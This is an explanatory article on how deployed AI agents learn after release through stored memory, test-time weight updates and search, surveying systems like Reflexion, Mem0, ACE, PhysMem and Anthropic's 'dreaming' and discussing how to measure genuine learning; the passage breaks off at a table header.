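# How AI agents can improve after deployment through memory, weight updates and search, and how to tell whether they do

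## What can change in an AI agent after it is deployed

An AI agent consists of a large language model that acts over many steps through tools, and the software that runs it. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. It uses tools by writing commands, for example to search the web, edit a file or query a database. When a developer releases an agent, the model's training has normally stopped, and the same model handles every task. The agent can still improve with use. It can keep records of past work, train further on the tasks it meets, or use more computation to try and check alternatives.

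Suppose a company that sells garden tools gives an agent access to its sales database without describing what is in it. On Monday, an analyst asks how much German customers spent in March. The agent lists the tables, finds the orders in one named t_ord2, adds up the prices and gets a total that looks far too large. It checks some individual rows and works out that the German branch enters prices in cents, while every other branch uses whole euros. It also finds that a column named xst marks cancelled orders. It gives the right answer after eight queries. On Friday, the analyst asks which product earned the most in Germany in April. The question is new, but answering it requires the same knowledge of the tables, the price units and how cancelled orders are marked.

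*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, built from real Amazon product data. It has forty questions about ten tables. Column names are abbreviated, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The researchers estimate that an agent that had noted the layout would need one query for a typical question, while an agent starting without notes would need two or three.

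### Weights, context and harness

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training and normally stay fixed in use. The context is the text the model receives each time it produces an output: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the analyst's question, and the result of every query so far. The context window is the maximum length of this text.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, carries out any command the model returns, adds the result to the context, and repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a step limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters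 and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions, such as a step limit or an automatic check. Of the functions listed in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the important ones for learning are determining what the model receives, where the agent's state is kept, and when the work may stop.

A test score measures an agent's model and harness working together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If an engineer rewrites the harness between two tests, the score may rise even though the model is the same and the agent has learned nothing from its earlier work.

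A standard agent handling Friday's question has no record of Monday's session. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so a call can draw on earlier work only if that work is in the context sent with it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means a program has to send the full conversation again with every request to continue it. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) On Monday, the eighth query could build on the seventh only because the harness had put the first seven back into the context. The session closes once the analyst has her answer, and the next one starts without that context. Anthropic's engineers made the same point about long projects in a post that VentureBeat quoted, writing that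 each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

People disagree about how much this holds agents back. Developers evidently think it is worth fixing, and Anthropic now describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

### Three routes from Monday to Friday

Researchers often treat an agent as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write it as π_θ(· | c), where θ stands for the weights, c for the context and the dot for any action. For a given model design, the policy depends only on θ and c, so an agent's past experience can change its later behaviour only by changing its weights or its context.

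The context has four parts, c = (p, q, M, h), where p is the standing instructions and tool descriptions, q is the question, M is whatever the harness has kept from earlier tasks, and h is the record of steps taken so far on the present task. In a standard agent, M is empty and the weights θ never change. Everything the agent learns during a task goes into h, which disappears when the task ends.

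Memory here means filling M. After Monday's task, the harness saves a note ("German prices are in cents; xst marks cancelled orders"), and on Friday it adds the note to the context along with the question. The model can then write a correct query almost at once. This is called in-context learning, which means that the context changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. It also happens within a single task, as when the agent checked the units on Monday because the total looked suspicious, but memory makes the effect last beyond the task.

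A stored note takes effect on the next task and requires no training. The analyst can also read, correct or delete it. But Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that the context window limits how much experience fits, that each experience included leaves less room for others, and that a longer context requires more computation.

Test-time training changes θ instead. Between Monday and Friday, a training program uses transcripts of past attempts, and some signal of how well they went, to shift the weights slightly so that the actions that led to good answers become more probable. On Friday, M is still empty and the context contains only the instructions and the question, but the model divides German prices by a hundred because its weights have changed. One transcript provides little to train on, and Mirtaheri and colleagues had their agents make sixteen parallel attempts at a task before each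 update. Changed weights persist without taking up any of the context window. However, changing them takes considerable resources, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on another. For example, the garden-tool agent might start dividing French prices by a hundred as well. The analyst also can't correct such an error by finding and deleting it in the weights, as one could with a line of text.

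Search leaves both θ and M unchanged and uses more computation on the current task. The agent generates several candidate actions or answers and chooses among them. On Friday, the harness might have the model write ten different queries, run them all, and pass the results to a verifier. The verifier is whatever judges the candidates, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a scoring program or another model. In symbols, the harness draws candidates y₁, …, yₙ from the same policy and returns the one that the verifier V scores highest.

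Trying ten queries may well produce a better answer on Friday. It would have done the same on Monday with the same amount of computation, and the company will have to repeat the search next Monday because the agent keeps nothing it found. Search becomes adaptation only when the harness stores the results. The harness can save the winning query in memory M, or a training program can use the winning attempt to adjust the weights θ. The same is true of agents that search over versions of their own instructions, tools or code (p). An improved p helps next week only if the harness keeps it.

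### Where the ideas came from

These ideas are decades older than language-model agents. Mirtaheri and colleagues trace test-time training to 2020 work by Sun and colleagues on image classifiers. Before labelling a test picture, the program adjusted its weights by training on a task made from that picture, such as working out how far it had been rotated, which required no human label.

The closest ancestor of agent memory is case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s. A case-based system keeps a library of solved problems, retrieves the one most similar to a new problem, adapts its solution, and adds the result to the library. Today's agents follow much the same cycle with their stored notes and transcripts, using a language model to adapt the old solutions.

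Search is older still. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of specialist game-playing programs with Claude Shannon's 1950 chess paper and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, and goes on to AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program that combined search with learned estimates of good moves and winning positions. Samuel's program already used stored results to improve its search. It looked ahead from a position, saved the position with the resulting score, and used that score when the position came up in later games. Each saved score let the later search look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

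### Why a better score on Friday is hard to read

Two questions are too few to show whether an agent learns from experience. Researchers therefore use a task stream, a sequence of related tasks given one after another, so that earlier ones can inform later ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues assembled theirs from existing tests: one consists of 22 reported issues in a single Python library, another of 44 faulty queries to a single financial database, each in a random order. The tasks have to have something in common, or there is nothing to carry over. Asawa and colleagues add that the common element should be something the model could not have picked up in its original training, because otherwise a strong model and a learning agent look the same. (Their vocabulary differs: they call the whole sequence a task and each problem in it an instance.)

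An attempt is one complete run of the agent at a task; Anthropic calls it a trial. Feedback is any information that comes back about how an attempt went. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, feedback has three parts: a reward between 0 and 1, whether the attempt succeeded, and some text, such as how many tests passed. The garden-tool agent might get an error message from the database, or a remark from the analyst that a total cannot be right. Sometimes an agent gets hardly any feedback. In a disease-forecasting sequence that Asawa and colleagues devised, the agent gets no score between problems and has to judge its conclusions by whether successive studies agree. An agent with so little feedback can easily store a mistake.

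Now suppose the analyst asks ten questions on Monday and ten on Friday, and the agent gets six right on Monday and eight on Friday. At least five explanations fit:

- The agent has learned a regularity. It has a record that German prices are in cents, or a habit of treating them so, and this helps with questions it has never met.
- It has stored an answer. One of Friday's questions repeats one of Monday's, and the agent copies out the old total, which is no help with anything else.
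- It had more attempts. If an agent answers a question correctly 60% of the time, three independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a reliable verifier will pick it out.
- Friday's questions were easier.
- It was chance. The outputs of a model vary from one run to the next. An agent with a constant 60% success rate on equally hard questions will get at least two more right on Friday than on Monday in about one week out of four.

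Only the regularity counts as learning in the sense most people mean when they say an agent improves with experience. A stored answer may be useful to the company, but it gives no reason to expect better work on next month's questions.

The basic tool for telling these apart is the stateless baseline, which is the same agent run on the same tasks with everything it has learned erased before each task. The agent's gain is its score minus the baseline's. If the erased agent also gets eight right on Friday, experience explains little, and easier questions are the more likely cause. The comparison works, according to Asawa and colleagues, because whatever makes a question easy or hard for a particular system affects both runs alike. The baseline also helps distinguish a model that is improving from a strong one that may score well from the start and learn nothing.

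Comparing an agent's performance with and without its records doesn't show whether a gain came from stored answers or learned regularities, because erasing the records removes both. The comparison controls for extra attempts only if the erased agent gets the same number. The baseline score also varies by chance, so *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses the average of five stateless runs as its reference point.

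The gain can also be negative. Suppose the company's technicians convert the German prices to whole euros on Wednesday. On Friday, the agent with the note still divides by a hundred and reports revenues a hundred times too small, while the agent without the note looks at the rows and gets the revenues right. Asawa and colleagues included a similar change in their database test. Some columns and tables change after the twentieth question, and an agent that keeps relying on its earlier findings will write queries that no longer fit the database.

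## Memory: how an agent records experience and uses it again

Several steps had to happen before the garden-tool agent's note about German prices could help the agent on Friday, or mislead it after Wednesday's conversion. Something had to record Monday's work, summarize it in one line, store that line, retrieve it when a related question came in, and add it to the context. After Wednesday, someone had to notice that the line was wrong and correct it. Memory systems differ mostly in how they carry out these steps, and one step can fail even when the others work.

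Two formulas describe the cycle. Let S_t be the store, meaning everything the harness has kept after task t. Then:

S_t = U(S_{t−1}, h_t, f_t)

M_{t+1} = R(S_t, q_{t+1})

U is the rule for updating the store, using the old store, the record h of the task the agent has just finished, and any feedback f. R is the retrieval rule, which takes the next question q and selects M, the part of the store that goes into the context. If the store is small, M can be all of it. If the store is too large to fit, a note may have no effect for months, because the model only receives M.

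### What to record, and when

The simplest record is the session transcript, which the harness can save without using the model to decide what to keep. Monday's transcript would hold the list of tables, all eight queries, every row the database returned, and the answer. Most of that is useless on Friday, but condensing it requires predicting what will matter for future questions.

It also matters when the agent writes its notes. If it writes them while it works, a crash or a step limit won't erase what it has found. But each note uses a step that could have gone to the task, and the agent may write down a guess before it knows whether the guess is right. If the harness has the agent write notes after the task, they can take the feedback into account. A separate program can also review many sessions later, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Comparing sessions can help identify the cause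 of an error. A German total that looks too large could have several causes, but if dividing by a hundred fixed the total in five sessions, there is little doubt about the cause.

### Seven ways to keep Monday's session

The early memory systems came in 2023 and 2024. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short paragraph about what went wrong in a failed attempt, and added that paragraph to the context for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the agent solved 91%, while GPT-4 alone solved 80%. The agent retried the same problem each time, so part of that difference may come from the extra attempts.

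Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues described the same year, stored programs instead of prose. GPT-4 wrote a program for a job such as crafting a pickaxe, a second call to GPT-4 checked whether the job had succeeded, and the harness filed the program under a description of what it did. Later programs could call earlier ones. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as previous agents. An agent can test a program by running it, but only some kinds of knowledge can be written as programs.

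*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) covers web tasks, where agents often repeat the same clicks with different details. Its method extracts the sequence of steps that several transcripts share and replaces the details with blanks. Its success rate was about 1.5 times the baseline's on WebArena, a test of about 800 tasks on working copies of websites.

Newer systems do more to maintain the store. Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) extracts single facts from a conversation and compares each with the most similar facts already in the store. A model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing. On questions about long conversations, Mem0 scored about 67%, while a model with the entire conversation in its context scored about 73%. So the extraction lost some information but saved a lot of computation.

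ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies drawn from both failed and successful attempts. Each strategy has a title, a one-line description and a few sentences of advice. The agent usually has no correct answers to check against, so a language model judges which attempts succeeded, and that model's errors can pass into the advice.

ACE, short for agentic context engineering, maintains a playbook of numbered entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or harmed. After each task, the model identifies lessons in one call and proposes small edits in another, and an ordinary program merges the edits into the playbook. The edits are kept small because a model can lose most of its memory when it rewrites all of it at once. In one run by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who designed ACE, a single rewrite shrank a memory of 18,282 tokens (words or parts of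 words) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent had managed with no memory.

Each of these systems would keep something different from Monday's session:

| Form of record | What the agent keeps from Monday | Likely trouble later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | All eight queries and their results | Two useful facts among hundreds of lines |
| Reflection (Reflexion) | "My total was far too large because I took cents for euros. Look at sample rows before adding up." | The agent may have blamed the wrong cause |
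| Code skill (Voyager) | A function that returns revenue for a given country and month, with the unit and cancelled orders handled | It runs without an error after the units change, and returns a wrong number |
| Workflow (Agent Workflow Memory) | "List the tables, open [orders table], check units in a few rows, remove cancelled orders, add up" | The agent repeats checks that a stored fact would have spared it |
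| Facts (Mem0) | "German prices are in cents." "xst marks cancelled orders." | They become false, and nothing shows how the agent knew them |
| Strategy (ReasoningBank) | "If a total looks implausible, compare units across branches." | Too general to save many queries |
| Playbook (ACE) | Entry 14: "German prices are in cents. Helped 3, harmed 0." | The counts are only as good as the feedback |

The facts and the function save the agent the most work on Friday, but the Wednesday conversion makes them wrong. The strategy saves less work, but it stays true after the conversion, and an agent that followed it would probably catch the new error. Which record is better therefore depends on how often the database changes and how much work an extra query takes.

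### Exploring before the first task

An agent using any of these methods starts with no recorded experience to draw on. In *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues had agents explore a website before giving them any task on it. The model acts as different kinds of user, tries things those users might want to do, and records what each action changes on the site. These records go into the context when the real tasks begin. The garden-tool company could similarly let its agent explore the database over the weekend before it starts work.

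On the 48 WebArena tasks that involve more than one website, success rose from 2% to 23%, or from one task to roughly eleven. That is a large gain, but the agent still failed more than three-quarters of these tasks. Unlike an agent that learns from work, an agent that explores has to guess which parts of the site will matter, and it gets no feedback from anyone who needs the result. An agent exploring the sales database alone might well find that German prices look different, but it would be less likely to find out that the analyst excludes cancelled orders from revenue.

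### Finding the right record

Once the store is too large to include whole, many harnesses retrieve records by similarity. A small model converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness does the same for the new question and returns the k records whose lists are closest to the question's. This works when the question resembles the record the agent needs. But Friday's question was which product earned the most in Germany in April, and the note "xst marks cancelled orders" is not very similar to it. The harness may well leave that note out, and the agent will then count cancelled orders as revenue.

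Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had a rule in memory for every puzzle that came back. Its harness, however, picked six entries from memory before the agent had seen the puzzle, and these included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Someone who looked only at the agent's score might have concluded that its notes were poor.

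Raising k, the number of records the agent retrieves, brings in more relevant records but also more irrelevant ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank on WebArena's shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 39% of the time with no memory, about 50% with strategies from one earlier task, and about 44% with strategies from four. The extra records were presumably true of the tasks they came from, but they drew the model's attention away from the relevant one.

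The alternative is to give the agent a search tool. It can then search for "order status" once it has seen a column it doesn't understand. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the software company Hatchery, argues for relying on this entirely, by keeping the raw logs, condensing nothing in advance and letting the agent query them. He claims the best results on all major memory benchmarks, but this is a company's account of its own tests. By contrast, theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that his company built a product around searching past transcripts and then found that it gave no benefit on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context.

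The two findings may be compatible. A memory benchmark usually has questions about things that came up in earlier sessions, so the answers are in the logs by design. In a software project, the code and its documentation already contain most of what the earlier sessions produced. The sales database is in between, because it contains the prices but no note that some are in cents.

### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

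Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers most of the cycle in one set of experiments. It defines memory as what an agent saves in readable form and keeps from one session to the next. Park's Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), explains that this definition excludes changes to the weights. It also excludes compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation so that the same work can continue.

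Anthropic divides memory into four layers. The lowest is the transcripts. Above them are the notes the agent has chosen to write, and above those are what Anthropic calls memory representations, such as a wiki with linked pages on different subjects. The top layer is injected context, a short text that the agent receives at the start of every session. At the garden-tool company, this text might be one line giving the location of the notes on the database. A higher layer doesn't need to repeat the information below it if it shows the agent where to find it.

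One experiment used the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, the test that Asawa and colleagues designed. Each question began a new session, and only a folder of files carried over. After answering, the agent received the correct solution and could write notes for later. The average scores, as Park gives them, rose in every case:

| Claude model | Gain from memory | Score with memory | Score without |
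|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | about 0.26 | about 0.82 | 0.564 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.189 | 0.833 | 0.644 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.183 | 0.838 | 0.655 |

Opus 5 started well behind the two newer models and nearly caught up. All three lacked knowledge of the database's layout, which notes could supply. This is the best controlled of Anthropic's results, since the model and the questions were the same in both conditions. However, the feedback was more informative than an agent would usually get, because it relied on the correct answer to every question. An analyst who needed the agent would not have all those answers, and without that feedback more false notes would get through.

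The instructions for taking notes also mattered, and which ones worked best depended on the model. More explicit instructions raised an older model's score in one experiment from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica. The stronger Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write. A harness designed around an older model's weaknesses can therefore limit a newer model's performance.

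A second experiment used the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players win badges as they progress. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study, describes the notes and progress of two models after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, made notes on nearly everything, often creating a new file for each battle, item or character. It had 413 files in 225 folders, close to a million characters of text, and one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had ten files with about 43,000 characters, and four badges.

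Many of Sonnet's notes were soon out of date because the state of the game kept changing. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 wrote down plans and rules that it had tested, and left out things like its money and position, which it could read off the screen at any time.

Anthropic attributes Fable's lead to this more selective note-taking, but the experiment can't establish that. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, released more than a year later, and would probably have won more badges with any notes. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the comparison also rests on one game per model, described by the company that makes both. A better test would have the same model play several games with each kind of notes. The 17 steps of filing are more convincing evidence, because the harm from bad notes is clear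 there whatever the model.

### Dreaming

Dreaming is Anthropic's name for reviewing memory between sessions. Park traces the idea of using idle time this way to "sleep-time compute", a slightly earlier proposal from the company Letta and researchers at Berkeley. Anthropic introduced dreaming as a trial feature for programmers in May 2026 (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the program reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store. It leaves the old store unchanged, so a bad revision can be discarded.

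The November study includes an example from a later part of *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon from its western entrance to its eastern exit. The player can drop from a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up. Claude used a building outside the entrance as a landmark, but had wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. Each time Claude came out of the building, it concluded that it had crossed the cave. It fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city on the far side.

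The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word transcript of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. Starting from the corrected notes, Claude went back into the cave and reached the city in slightly under 2,000 steps. Anthropic describes only one run with each version of the note, so the example is weak evidence of how often dreaming catches such errors or introduces new ones. But it does show why the transcript was worth keeping, since neither the agent nor a later reviewer could have discovered from the note alone that the building was on the other side.

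Dreaming can also build new structures, such as a wiki. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal documents, some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running on Opus 5 wrote and revised the wiki over 128 consecutive sessions. The researchers then asked a model 25 test questions and measured the share of grading criteria its answers met. With the wiki alone, the share rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128, as IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports. A search tool with no wiki reached 53% (IT之家 gives 54%), and the two together reached 61%.

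After 128 sessions of work, the wiki on its own was still slightly worse than ordinary search. It was useful as an addition to search, and it saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If the agents had read each document just once, it would take 21,000 questions at that rate to recover the tokens they spent reading. The test had only 25 questions, so the eight-point lead could easily be smaller or larger on another set.

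The benefit was greater where an answer had to combine several documents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, on documents about company mergers, answers to such questions met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search (also reported in Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél*, 2026). Park reports no clear benefit on a task where most answers were in a single document. This difference is what one would expect, because the terms of ten contracts can be combined once in a wiki page but must be combined again for every question with search. A page about one contract adds little to the contract itself.

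The wiki is also a different kind of memory from the Pokémon notes, because the agents built it mostly from documents that people had already written. That is useful to a company, but it is closer to preparing a reference book than to learning from one's own mistakes.

More generally, Kumar claims that with strong models, dreaming adds nothing over letting the agent search its logs. If he is right, it is probably because a strong model can condense the logs when a question arrives, and knowing the question helps it do so. Anthropic's merger experiment suggests otherwise, although it compared dreaming with searching documents, not with an agent searching its own history. Running both approaches on the same task stream with the same total computation, including the computation used for dreaming, would settle the disagreement, but nobody appears to have done this.

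### Testing a record before relying on it

The agent on Mt. Moon treated a guess as a fact. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for robots, is designed to prevent this mistake by requiring every rule to pass a test before it enters long-term memory. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, planned what the robot should do, such as which stone to stack next, and separate software moved the arm. Neither the model's weights nor the arm's software changed, so any improvement had to come from better decisions.

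After each action, the harness stores what the camera showed, what the robot did and whether it worked. It then compares the result with the rules that were in the context, using a score that Li and colleagues call resonance:

ρ = (number of active rules that fit the result) / (number of active rules)

If the model was given four rules and the result contradicts one, ρ is 0.75. Any value under 1 counts as a surprise and triggers a review. The harness groups similar experiences, and a model proposes hypotheses to explain them, each in one of three forms: avoid doing X when Y, prefer doing X when Y, or do X before Y. The robot tests the hypotheses as it works. A hypothesis becomes a principle if it reaches a confidence of about 0.8 with at least three supporting cases, and is dropped if its confidence is low and at least two cases contradict it.

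The confidence in a hypothesis depends only on attempts at the particular action it concerns, and not on whether the whole task succeeded. A good choice of stone therefore keeps its credit even if a later one brings the stack down. (The formula that the paper prints for this can only raise the confidence or leave it where it is, so rejecting a hypothesis must depend on something the formula omits.)

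In a simulated task of fitting bricks together, at medium difficulty, the results were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tested principles (PhysMem) | 76% |
| Free-form reflections, in the style of Reflexion | 61% |
| No memory | 53% |
| Past experiences retrieved directly | 23% |

In the last row, the robot did less than half as well with its raw experiences as without them. Li and colleagues explain that scenes rarely repeat exactly, and an action that worked in one scene can be wrong in another that looks similar. When the harness retrieved experiences more selectively, success returned to 53%, so the experiences no longer hurt performance but still didn't improve it.

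Trials with a real robot arm, each lasting more than half an hour, gave similar results. In a task of fitting irregular parts into a space, the score rose from −1 to 9.7 with memory and stayed near zero without it. In a ball-pushing task, after the researchers switched to new types of ball, further learning during the task raised success from 10% to 40%. Principles learned earlier gave the robot a good start only where the physics was similar.

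The gain in the brick task ranged from 5 percentage points with Gemini-ER-1.5 to 23 with Gemini-3-Flash. Li and colleagues take this to mean that PhysMem brings out what the model already knows about physics rather than teaching it anything new. If so, a memory system that works well with one model may help a weaker one very little.

PhysMem suits robots because a robot immediately sees the result of its action, such as whether a stone falls or stays in place. The garden-tool agent has a harder time noticing mistakes. After Wednesday's conversion, the database returns the wrong German total with no error message, so nothing prompts a review unless the agent has some idea of what the total should be or the analyst objects. The agent might therefore make a habit of checking a few current rows before using any stored fact about units, which takes one query.

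### Correcting and deleting

Some memory systems never remove anything. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, reports a study in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added new records scored 0.21, and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Such a store can contain both "German prices are in cents" and "German prices are in euros", and both are a good match for a question about German prices. Dates on the records would help the model choose between them. Replacing the old record, as Mem0 tries to do, removes the conflict, but only if the model recognises that the two records are about the same thing.

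Shared memory adds another way to lose information. Lorica describes agents that analysed contracts and updated one table at the same time. They overwrote each other's work, so the table ended up with only 41 of the 57 facts it should have held. A rebuilt memory, with one page per contract and the terms copied word for word, held all 57. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other. Such protection can stop two agents from saving the same file at once, but an agent can still rewrite a page and leave out something another agent deliberately added.

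The same product logs which agent and session each memory came from, and lets the owner return to an earlier version or remove content from the history. This matters most when a false note has been in use for some time, whether the agent wrote it by mistake or an outsider planted it. The owner can then find the session that produced it and look for other notes from the same source.

Deleting a record completely is hard because each layer of memory may contain a copy. Suppose the analyst removes the line about cents from the agent's notes. The Monday transcript still contains the discovery, a wiki page on the German branch may repeat it, and the next round of dreaming could recreate the note from the transcript. Deleting the transcript too would remove that source, but then nobody could check the remaining notes against it, as Claude did on Mt. Moon. PhysMem, for example, saves space by removing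 the experiences behind a hypothesis once it becomes a principle. If the principle later turns out to be wrong, the robot has to gather the evidence again. For the garden-tool company, it would be safer to correct the note than to delete it, changing it to say "German prices were in cents until Wednesday and are now in euros." A later review of the old transcript would then be less likely to bring the old rule back.

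## Updating the model's weights during use, and how this compares with memory

The garden-tool company could also train the model on Monday's session instead of keeping notes. It would need access to the model's weights, a way to turn Monday's work into a training signal, and a way to check that the training hadn't harmed the model's other abilities.

### One update, step by step

Test-time training follows the same basic procedure whatever the model is learning:

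1. The training program chooses data, such as the text of the current task, examples that came with it, or the agent's own attempts.
2. It computes a loss L, a number that gets lower as the model's outputs get closer to what the data call for. A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the desired text.
3. It shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the shift. One such shift is an optimizer step, and an update may consist of several.
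4. The model answers with the new weights.
5. The program restores the old weights or keeps the new ones for the next task.

If the data are the agent's own attempts, those attempts have to come before the update, and only later attempts benefit.

Weight updates let an agent build on experience only if the program keeps the new weights after the task. Improvements can then accumulate, but so can harm. If the program restores the old weights, the update can't cause lasting damage, but the agent starts the next task no better than it started this one. Used this way, updating the weights is like search in that it uses more computation on one task.

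Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so researchers usually train a small adapter instead. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first, and training then changes only A and B. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. A company can keep one adapter per database or customer, all using the same copy of W.

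### Where the training signal comes from

The simplest training signal is self-supervised, meaning it needs only text. The program trains the model to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it. The garden-tool company could train on the database's list of tables this way, and the model would then assign higher probability to names like t_ord2 and xst. But this loss doesn't depend on whether the model answers questions correctly.

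Some tasks come with worked examples. In ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model on those pairs before it answered. A few pairs are very little to train on, so they made more by transforming the grids, for example by rotating them. If the rule still holds after rotation, the rotated pair is another correct example. Few of the analyst's questions would allow this.

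When the correct answers aren't available, a model can be trained using a majority vote among its own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, and training made the rewarded answers more probable. They report that the trained model can do better than the majority vote used to train it.

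*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote among a model's sampled answers can go wrong. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model gives most often, or the model's most common answer may be wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first problem. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the right answer wins about 68% of votes with five samples and about 85% with twenty-five. If the model is right only 40% of the time, going from five samples to twenty-five lowers the right answer's chance of winning from about 32% to 15%.

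Training then makes the error worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the next vote. The German prices would be a typical case. If most attempts overlook the cents, they agree on a total that is a hundred times too large, and the model becomes more confident in it. The paper proposes checking answers with a tool, which for the prices could be a query that looks at a few rows.

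A model can also write its own training examples. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called test-time self-improvement (TT-SI). The model scores the actions it could take. If the gap between the two most probable actions is below a threshold, the model writes one question similar to the real one, with an answer. The program trains an adapter on this pair, the model uses the adapter to answer the real question, and the program then deletes it. On one test, the threshold rule selected 190 of 294 questions, including 96% of those the model would have answered incorrectly and 53% of those it would have answered correctly.

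The training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, from 54.66% to 60.14% on four tests of tool use. The model had received no new facts, so the training must have helped it use what it already knew. Acikgoz and colleagues call this sharpening and note that it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as the meaning of xst. Voting achieved more than half of the same gain without training. When the untrained model answered each question five times and the majority decided, accuracy was 58.05%. Training and voting together gave 61.90%.

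In one comparison, on a test with 294 questions, adding an example the agent had written itself to the context raised accuracy by about 2 points, while training the weights on it raised accuracy by about 6 points. The agent did not retain what it learned in either case.

The most reliable training signal is a reward from the environment, such as whether a program passes its tests. TTT-Discover uses such rewards to train a model on one hard problem at a time, but an agent that does a series of tasks can also keep the trained weights for the next task.

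### Teaching the model a single fact

If the analyst mentions in passing that xst marks cancelled orders, the agent has only that sentence to learn from, and no reward. Song, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weight update can store a fact like this in *Beyond Perplexity* (2026). They made up access codes, such as parvon-522 for the "keldon archive", and trained a LoRA adapter on a sentence stating the code. Then they removed the sentence from the context and asked for the code. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

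One optimizer step lowered every model's loss on both the sentence and the correct answer. Many studies of test-time training measure success by such a drop in loss. But no model produced a correct code, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. In one case, the loss on the answer fell from 5.29 to 4.70, which means its probability nearly doubled, from about 0.5% to 0.9%. The model still printed "1234567890", to which it assigned a higher probability.

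More training did produce the codes, at a high price. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Optimizer steps | Correct code, direct question | Correct code, reworded question | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
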